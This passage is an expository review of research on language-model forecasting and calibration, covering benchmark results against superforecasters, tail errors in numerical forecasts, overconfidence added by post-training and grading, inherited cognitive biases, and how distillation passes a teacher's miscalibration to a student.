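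Accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions has improved more clearly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that Brier scores improved from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 a year later. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup forecasting tournament for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

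These results don't settle how well calibrated the underlying models are, because the best systems also search for news and combine several models. Some may also rely on human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, but the objection is fair, because a model that copies a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated even if its own judgment is poor.

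Strong results on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a short list of famous problems in mathematics) that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this among many cases in which these forecasters underestimated AI progress. One miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor calibration, and the other misses aren't independent evidence, because advances in AI tend to happen together.

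### Growth followed by a crash

Yes-or-no questions can miss an error in the tail of a numerical forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) looked for such errors in 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each quantity. The outcome should fall below the 90th percentile nine times in ten. The researchers scored these forecasts with CRPS and compared the scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. They report rank correlations, which would be +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

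Their first set of questions came from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers had AI players play the games and paused each one partway through. The models read a report on the game and forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or population. Because the games were new, no model could have memorized the outcomes.

The correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest of seven forecast horizons and −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to forecast worse. But on yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.45.

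A difference between the questions can't explain this reversal. Merrill and colleagues took the numerical forecasts of four quantities that often fall in these games and calculated the probability each forecast gave to the quantity exceeding its median outcome. More capable models did better when scored on that probability (+0.50) but worse when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS (−0.51).

The cause is mostly the 90th percentile. The penalty is 0.9 times the distance between that percentile and the outcome if the outcome is above it, and 0.1 times the distance if the outcome is below it. CRPS in effect averages such penalties over all percentiles.

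Suppose an epidemic is growing fast, an intervention stops it, and the number of cases on the date being forecast turns out to be 500. Two models both put their 75th percentile at 1,000 cases, so they give the same 25% chance of more than 1,000 cases and get the same Brier score on that question. But one model puts its 90th percentile at 2,000 and is penalized 150 for it, while the other puts it at 200,000 and is penalized 19,950. The lower tail has no comparable danger, because a case count can't fall below zero.

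The game forecasts followed this pattern. For the 90th percentile, the correlation between model capability and forecast quality fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while for the 10th percentile it barely changed. More capable models detected growth better and projected it further, which led to large errors when the growth stopped.

The more capable models' 90th percentiles were nevertheless better calibrated in the everyday sense, because the share of outcomes below them was closer to 90% for both the game and measles. Averaged over all the models, that share was only 61% for the game and 21% for the measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead that the researchers also collected. The more capable models scored worse on CRPS because their overshoots were so large. Merrill and colleagues describe those overshoots as the more common case, but that doesn't fit the measles figures,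 where 79% of outcomes were above the average model's 90th percentile. Someone who only wants to know how often cases will exceed a limit might still prefer the more capable model, but a hospital that orders beds in proportion to the model's 90th percentile would not.

To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases rose exponentially until an intervention cut transmission. They gave the models 60 days of rising cases as unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, they also used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped. More capable models did worse than less capable ones on the epidemics but better on the straight-line series, so a sudden drop alone wasn't enough to produce the effect. The researchers didn't test rapid growth that continues uninterrupted.

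| Series | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Influenza in the US, recent seasons | +0.14 |

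Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because a change of course had already happened in each, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in use. The measles data are a fairer test because they cover 1,339 state-seasons from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and the researchers didn't select them by severity. The measles result is somewhat fragile, though, because without the three Mistral models the correlation at 16 weeks weakens to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant.

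The influenza result is indistinguishable from zero. This fits the proposed cause, because even the most explosive historical flu epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. The result also suggests that the effect doesn't come from disease data in general.

Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. The models had the relevant knowledge, since when the researchers asked four of them directly about the 12 hyperinflations, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual figure.

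### Size and post-training in one family of models

More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in size, training data and post-training all at once. Merrill and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, using models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested each size in a "base" version, which has only had pretraining, and an "instruct" version, which has also had post-training. Each model continued each of 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times. The prompts contained only numbers, because base models don't reliably follow instructions.

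Both size and post-training made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. At 210 days, the larger base model's average error was about 22 times the smaller one's, after the researchers trimmed the most extreme series. Post-training multiplied the error by at least ten in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and in 63% for the larger. For the typical epidemic, it multiplied the smaller model's error by 1.19 and the larger model's by 34. On the straight-line series, post-training raised the smaller model's error by about 20% and did not raise the larger model's.

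This is direct evidence of bad numerical forecasts. The instruct models descend from the base models' weights, but the failure is larger in them, so they didn't simply inherit it. Post-training included several steps, and the experiment doesn't show which one made the failure worse. It also doesn't show whether the same thing would happen when models state percentiles, since these models only continued a series of numbers.

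Merrill and colleagues limit their claim to series that grow faster than a straight line and may then change course. In the game forecasts, the size of the effect also depended heavily on one quantity, the treasury. Without it, the correlation at the longest horizon weakened to −0.26, which is not statistically significant. Most models had little or no reasoning time on the real and simulated series, but giving three of them more time barely changed their long-range measles forecasts.

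### Confidence about rare diseases

Medical diagnosis gives a different kind of tail case, in which the correct answer is itself rare. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the recorded symptoms and signs of 2,000 real patients with confirmed diagnoses. The models listed up to five possible diseases and stated their confidence in each. Some patients had ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

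A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters put the right disease first in 40.6% of the less rare cases and 4.3% of the ultra-rare ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 to 0.73, so its average confidence probably stayed near 80% in both groups. A doctor who saw only the confidence would have had little warning that the model was much less reliable on ultra-rare diseases.

The model's stated confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking its diagnoses. In about 90% of comparisons between a right and a wrong ultra-rare diagnosis, the right one had the higher confidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer and far larger model, put the right disease first in 22.4% of the ultra-rare cases it answered with reasoning switched on. That is a large gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the newer model's stated confidence was better calibrated.

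This study and the exam results concern a model's confidence in its own answer, and don't measure how well a model forecasts a one-in-a-thousand event.

### Forecasts too timid for their own analysis

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, found what looks like underconfidence in an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Expert forecasters audited 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes several in which the agent gave a less confident final probability than its own analysis supported.

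One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent wrote that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had previously drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries, and it calculated a turnout of 1.34 million, just over the threshold. It called the ratio unstable and gave a 25% chance, but more than two million people voted.

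In another case, the agent described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, and cited a precedent, but gave this an 8% chance. The Council then adopted a resolution that way. The agent also named pressures that could lead to direct contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, but gave confirmed contact a 10% chance, and contact followed. In an example that doesn't fit this pattern, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, but it fell by only about 5%.

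The auditors began with forecasts that had gone badly, so these cases can't show how often the agent is too timid. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 8% to a hundred events, about eight of them would happen, and those eight would be among its worst forecasts. The election example is more informative than the others because a reader can see the error in the reasoning without knowing the outcome. A 34% chance might have been defensible given how unstable the ratio was, but the agent's own arithmetic pointed to something nearer 50%.

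### Persistence across versions

Some errors persist from one version to the next, and can even get worse. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models within the same company's line tended to make worse long-range game forecasts. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.80 among ten OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. It was −0.82 among five Anthropic models, though with so few models that could be chance.

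Li and colleagues found that the four Claude models also tended to do badly on the same questions. For events after mid-2025, the average correlation between two Claude models' squared errors was 0.75, compared with 0.53 between a Claude model and a Qwen model. Some questions surprise every forecaster, and two unrelated models that both stay close to the overall frequency of "yes" will have nearly identical errors. These are simpler explanations for the resemblance than descent or shared training data, though either of those could also contribute.

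Neither study changed an older model and checked whether its successor changed too. So the results show that some forecasting errors persist across versions, but not whether any version got them from its predecessor.

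## Which stage of training creates these flaws, and do they stay in the weights?

Cognitive biases seem to depend mostly on the pretrained model, while overconfidence develops mostly during post-training. If a developer builds a successor by redoing post-training on the same pretrained model, the successor will probably share many of its predecessor's biases, but its overconfidence will depend on the new post-training. If the developer starts from the finished assistant instead, the successor begins with both flaws.

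### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The main evidence on cognitive biases is an experiment that Itzhak and colleagues published in July 2025. They chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some bias tests. OLMo had been fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on each collection separately. The OLMo and T5 models trained on Flan should have similar biases if biases come from the fine-tuning data, while the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases if they come from the pretrained model.

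The researchers ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. That made 12 models, and each took tests for 32 biases. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. These are the scores on logically valid arguments, averaged over the seeds:

| Pretrained model | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
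|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

Neither pretrained model had a clear bias. After fine-tuning, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they had trained on. Something in the pretrained weights apparently determined the bias's direction, but the bias appeared only after fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the pretrained models would have missed it. This case is unusually clear, though. The researchers picked this bias because the two original models differed on it. They picked another, the preference for certain outcomes over better but uncertain ones, for the same reason, but its direction often differed between seeds.

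To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a vector, so that the distance between two vectors shows how much two models' biases differ. They then grouped the models by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data and checked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a single model it is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the average distance to models in its own group and *b* is the average distance to models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for meaningless ones.

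| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By an algorithm that saw only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pretrained model clearly beat grouping by fine-tuning data, and the algorithm's own groups nearly matched it. But every grouping scored low. On the 32-score vectors, models with the same pretrained ancestor were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different ancestors. Fine-tuning data also had a small but statistically significant effect on the scenario scores. The pretrained model had the larger influence, but both influences were modest, which supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that biases originate mainly in pretraining.

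Chance also had a large effect on some biases. Three OLMo models trained on the same data scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Someone comparing one old model with one new one could easily mistake differences like these for a change between generations.

The experiment used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This could have exaggerated the pretrained model's influence, so the researchers also tested six models that other groups had made by fully fine-tuning Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when they grouped these by pretrained model and 0.014 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data. This matches the pattern in the main experiment, but there are only ten ways to split six models into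 two groups of three. Even the best possible split would have a p-value of 0.1 under the main experiment's shuffling test.

All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. None of the 32 tests compares stated probabilities with outcomes. The results suggest that if a successor starts from the same pretrained weights and is fine-tuned on new data, its pattern of cognitive biases will partly resemble its predecessor's.

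### How much training it takes to wear a trait away

Fine-tuning in that experiment used a few hundred thousand examples, and a real successor may get far more. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tracks an inherited leaning towards certain values as reward models are trained. These models score answers during reinforcement learning, and developers usually build them from an existing language model. Because the study is about values, it is evidence about miscalibration only by analogy.

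In one study, researchers trained two reward models, one built from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B, on the same comparisons of better and worse answers. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based model gave relatively high scores to words about relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference.

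With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000. A striking gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group's method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

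The comparisons weren't designed to change these values. A developer who knew about the leaning and trained against it might need much less data. But developers can't train against a flaw they haven't noticed, and these results suggest that ordinary further training will weaken such a flaw without reliably erasing it.

### Why pretrained models start out fairly well calibrated

Overconfidence has a different history, because pretraining tends to work against it. Pretraining minimizes the log score of the next token, and a miscalibrated model gets a worse log score than it needs to. Suppose a model gives its answers to two-option questions a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them are right. Its average penalty is

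−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowered its probability to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining should find easy improvements like this one, even when the same answer can be worded in many ways. The model can make the correction only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The theory therefore predicts that pretrained models will be calibrated on short answers, but it does not predict calibration for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, or for models that have had post-training.

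They tested this on four sets of questions with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, measuring a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in any of these styles. The researchers have proved only part of their theory, but the results fit its predictions well.

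This pressure is weaker for rare events. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to the true rate of 1% barely improves the average log score, and few sentences in the training text depend on such a number. Pretraining also rewards agreement with the text, which may not reflect how often events actually happen. A 1% forecast may fit the business news but be too low for real suppliers.

### What post-training adds

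GPT-4 is the best-known example of lost calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the before-and-after charts.

Later work found the same loss in many open models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions on the exam MMLU-Pro, and calibration was much worse after post-training in all seven. These are four of the pairs:

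| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the calibration error came from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

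Some of that rise could come from the chat format instead of the weights. Post-trained models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and pretrained models don't. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six post-trained models with and without the markers. The average ECE on MMLU, an easier multiple-choice exam, was 0.062 for the pretrained models, 0.193 for the post-trained ones without the markers and 0.220 with them. About five-sixths of the increase therefore remained without the markers, which suggests that most of it is in the weights.

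The format had a larger effect when the researchers asked for confidence directly. They showed a model one of the four options, as if either the assistant or the user had proposed it, and asked how likely that option was to be right. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option appeared in the assistant's turn.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the change through successive stages of post-training in Tulu 3, a line of models built on Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released the weights after each stage. Each version answered 22,267 trivia questions, and an answer counted as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

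| Latest training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.1% |
| Training on preferred answers | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

The paper emphasizes that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. But confident right answers also became nearly four times as common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose only about threefold, to 13.5%. Even that share is less alarming than it looks, because the 95% cut-off applies to the average token. A three-token answer can pass with an overall probability of 0.95³, or 86%, and about 14% of answers at that probability should be wrong.

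The paper also understates the role of the chat format, judging by its own figures. One Llama model made 18 confident errors before post-training. After post-training, it made 108 without the chat format and 637 with it. The change in the weights alone raised the number sixfold, but most of the additional errors appeared only in the chat format.

Tulu 3 is a small example of inheritance through weights, because each training stage started from the weights of the one before. No later stage undid the overconfidence that an earlier one had added. But the later stages used the kind of training that tends to raise confidence, so the results don't show that the overconfidence would have survived more neutral training.

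These studies measure a model's confidence in its own answers. Fewer studies examine forecasts of outside events, but the Llama 3.1 epidemic forecasts also got worse with post-training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the way language models are tested contributes to confident errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 1,000 people's birthdays at random will get about three right and outscore a model that says "I don't know" every time. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave some.

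Taking away *c* points for a wrong answer changes the expected score of a guess to

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) These are the expected scores for guessing:

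| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining is better whenever the expected score for answering is negative. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can choose when to answer. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026. The argument shows what the usual grading rewards, but it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from that grading. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) provides some experimental support. It found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning could significantly reduce wrong answers.

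Guessing and overconfidence are not the same thing. A model could guess and then, when asked, correctly give its guess a 30% chance. But right-or-wrong rewards can also distort the probabilities with which a model chooses its words. Suppose a model can't tell whether the answer is A or B, and A is right in 60% of such cases. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its probabilities are calibrated and its expected reward is

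0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the model always answers A, its expected reward is 0.60. Training pushes the probability it gives A towards 100%, even though A is right only 60% of the time.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence climbed as it trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and that its calibration error on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, in small models, some rewards that also score confidence avoid this problem.

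Right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize a model for underestimating the chance of a rare event. If a supplier has a 5% chance of failing, the best yes-or-no answer is that it will survive. A model that puts the chance at 1% gives the same answer as one that puts it at 5%, so both get the same reward. A successor that started with the 1% estimate in its weights could go through a great deal of this training without any pressure to correct it.

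### Reward models that favour confident wording

Much post-training relies on reward models instead of an answer key, and reward models can favour confidence directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair.

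Models trained on such preferences also stated higher confidence than their earlier versions. On a set of common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

To test whether the reward model was the cause, Leng and colleagues retrained it to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. They ran the same reinforcement learning with the original and the corrected reward model. The corrected one produced better-calibrated language models with similar or higher accuracy. On school mathematics problems, one version of Llama3-8B had an ECE 6.4 points lower than after standard training. This is good evidence that the preference for confident wording causes part of the overconfidence, at least in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show how the original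 reward models acquired that preference.

### Does the overconfidence survive further changes to the weights?

Later fine-tuning can reduce miscalibration in a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's post-training ended with reinforcement learning. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct answers to seven sets of tasks and on examples of judging whether an answer was right. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) on those tasks fell to 0.034. Reinforcement learning on the same data left the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

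This seems to conflict with Tulu 3, where fine-tuning on example answers roughly doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong. The test questions probably explain the difference. The Qwen model was tested on the same kinds of tasks it had trained on, while Tulu 3 trained on a broad mixture of examples and was tested on trivia. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also gives this mismatch between training and test data as a reason fine-tuning harms calibration. The harm was smaller when training aimed for a probability slightly below 100% on each example answer. A successor trained on supplier forecasts with the true failure rates might therefore stop repeating its predecessor's 1% estimate but remain overconfident about everything else.

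Merging offers a more direct test of how overconfidence passes through weights. Hu and colleagues blended each model's weights from before and after post-training. In the simplest version,

merged weights = (1 − *λ*) × pretrained weights + *λ* × post-trained weights,

so *λ* is the post-trained model's share. The merged models had much less of the overconfidence than their share of post-trained weights would suggest. These are two results for Llama-3.1-8B:

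| Test | Post-trained share (*λ*) | ECE, post-trained model | ECE, merged model | Accuracy, post-trained model | Accuracy, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.074 | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.7 | 0.320 | 0.065 | 29.1% | 33.0% |

A merged model weighted 90% toward the post-trained model had little more than a third of that model's calibration error and was just as accurate. Hu and colleagues highlight the blends that did best, so the gains might be smaller on new questions. Merging also restored some of the pretrained model's toxicity. The researchers always merged an overconfident model with its own well-calibrated pretrained version, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer merged two overconfident assistants.

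A literature search found no direct test of whether these flaws survive continued pretraining. A suitable test would make one of two copies of a model overconfident about rare events, give both the same additional pretraining, and measure how much of the difference remained.

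## Does a student model learn its teacher's overconfidence?

A student that learns to reproduce its teacher's probabilities also learns their errors, and more training data doesn't help. Distillation can also make a student more overconfident than its teacher when the student sees only the teacher's top answers, or when the teacher has information that the student lacks. But some evidence suggests that students of less overconfident teachers can be more accurate, and less confident when they are wrong.

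### Why imitation copies errors

In the simplest kind of distillation, the student sees the teacher's probabilities, and training penalizes it for departing from them. The usual penalty is the log score, averaged over the teacher's probabilities instead of over real outcomes. If the teacher gives a supplier a probability *t* of failing and the student gives *s*, the penalty is

−*t* × ln *s* − (1 − *t*) × ln(1 − *s*),

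which is lowest when *s* = *t*. Take the teacher that gives 1% to suppliers that fail 5% of the time. A student that copies the 1% has an average penalty of 0.056, while a student that gives the correct 5% has a penalty of 0.081. Training therefore pushes the student away from the right answer.

Developers often mix the teacher's probabilities with real outcomes. If the two count equally, the best value for the student is halfway between them, at 3%. Adding real outcomes therefore reduces the inherited error without removing it.

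More data from the teacher reduces the noise in the student's estimate but doesn't move it from 1% toward 5%. If the student sees sampled outcomes ("fails" or "survives") instead of the 1% itself, its estimate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1% after 1,000 samples and within about 0.03 after 100,000.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, proved a version of this for linear regression. When the student trains on the average of *k* noisy answers from the teacher to each question, its expected squared error is

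*B* + *c* × *σ*²/*k* + *η*².

*B* is the average squared gap between the teacher's underlying predictions and the true values, *σ*² is the noise in the teacher's answers, *c* depends on the training and test inputs, and *η*² is the randomness of the outcomes themselves. Asking the teacher more often shrinks the middle term but doesn't change *B*.

### Using a biased teacher to find the student's errors

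Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved a stronger result and proposed a remedy. They constructed regression problems in which the teacher smooths its predictions too heavily. In the worst case, a student that matches this teacher keeps an error above a fixed constant, however many examples the teacher learned from and however well the developer tunes the student. With their remedy, the worst-case error is at most a constant times

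*R*² × (*σ*²/(*nR*²))^(2*β*/(2*α* + 1)).

Here *n* is the number of examples with known outcomes, *σ*² is the noise in those outcomes, and *R* limits how large and irregular the true pattern can be. *α* and *β* describe how quickly finer patterns fade in the teacher's and the student's data. If *α* and *β* both equal 1, a thousand times more data cuts this bound by a factor of 100. No method could improve on this rate with the same data.

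The remedy is to have the teacher predict the student's errors instead of the answers:

1. The student makes predictions for cases with known outcomes.
2. The teacher learns to predict how far off the student was.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the new cases that the student has to handle.
4. The student adjusts its predictions by some fraction of those estimates, and the process repeats.

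For example, this can work with a teacher whose estimates are always a fifth of the true value, so that it estimates a 5% failure rate as 1%. A student that copies it starts at 1%, which is four points too low. The teacher estimates that error as 0.8 points, and the correction moves the student to 1.8%. The next estimate is 0.64 points, which moves the student to 2.44%. After 20 rounds, it reaches 4.95%. Each correction removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the student approaches 5% even though the teacher understates every error.

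The method could fail if the teacher had a different bias. If the teacher's estimates were always four points too low, the method would detect no error in a student's estimate of 1%, and the student would keep giving that estimate. The method also requires real outcomes, such as a record of which suppliers failed. A company with that record could train the student on it directly, so the teacher is most useful when the student will assess different kinds of suppliers from those in the record.

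Yamamoto and Wainwright also tested the method on images of ten kinds of object, distorting them so that the student's cases differed from the teacher's. Plain copying had a slightly better log score under mild distortion, but the new method did better under heavy distortion. In one test, that advantage was clear only when the teacher was very limited. These results concern prediction error in small image classifiers, so they apply to the calibration of language models only by analogy.

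### Probabilities, single answers and written reasoning

How much of a teacher's uncertainty a student learns depends on which teacher outputs it trains on. Suppose that, on a set of questions, a calibrated teacher gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%. A student that trains on those probabilities can learn the 60% and stay calibrated. If it trains only on the teacher's top answer, the label is always A, so it learns to give A a probability of nearly 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

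Random sampling falls in between. Over many similar questions, about 60% of the sampled answers are A, and a student that can't tell the questions apart learns the right proportion. A student that memorizes each question learns near-certainty in whichever answer it happened to see. Ten such students might split six to four on the same question, so that their average is 60% even though each is nearly certain. (Sampling can also miss a rare answer altogether, which matters more when models train on each other's output for many generations.)

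Cui and Pei tested training on top answers with small classifiers. They measured the entropy of each model's probabilities, which is zero when a model gives one option 100% and grows as it spreads its probability among several. In Covertype, the task is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Task and type of model | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher's entropy | Student's entropy |
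|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype, logistic regression | 71.75% | 71.69% | 0.800 | 0.408 |
| Covertype, neural network | 80.96% | 79.29% | 0.459 | 0.221 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 91.90% | 91.85% | 0.233 | 0.094 |
| MNIST, neural network | 97.04% | 96.54% | 0.027 | 0.035 |

In three of the four cases the student's entropy was about half the teacher's or less, at nearly the same accuracy. On a question with two options, a fall from 0.459 to 0.221 would correspond to confidence rising from about 83% to 94%. With 10,000 test examples, the difference on Covertype is more than 50 times its standard error for both types of model, though a different training run might give a different result. Cui and Pei concluded that students largely preserve their teachers' uncertainty because the ranges of one standard deviation around the student's and teacher's averages overlap, but those ranges show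 how much entropy varies between test examples, not how precisely the averages were measured. Lower entropy is harmful only if the teacher wasn't already underconfident.

Their results for language models are less clear. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on biomedical questions and used it to teach a smaller version. In one comparison, students trained on a single sampled answer per question gave less varied answers than the teacher. In another, where every student was trained on the same fixed set of teacher answers, their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

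Cui and Pei also checked whether students were uncertain about the same questions as the teacher. The teacher's variability explained 7% of the differences in the students' variability when they trained on one answer per question, and 14% when they trained on five. It explained 15% for a student that trained on the original human-written answers and never saw the teacher's output. The teacher had trained on the same data, so a common cause, rather than inheritance, could account for the whole resemblance.

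They didn't test training on written reasoning. A worked solution gives the student more information than a bare answer does, but it usually presents one line of argument and may leave out the alternatives that the teacher nearly chose. Developers also tend to keep only solutions that reach the right answer. If each of these ends with "Confidence: 95%", the student never sees that confidence attached to a wrong answer.

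### A teacher that has seen the solution

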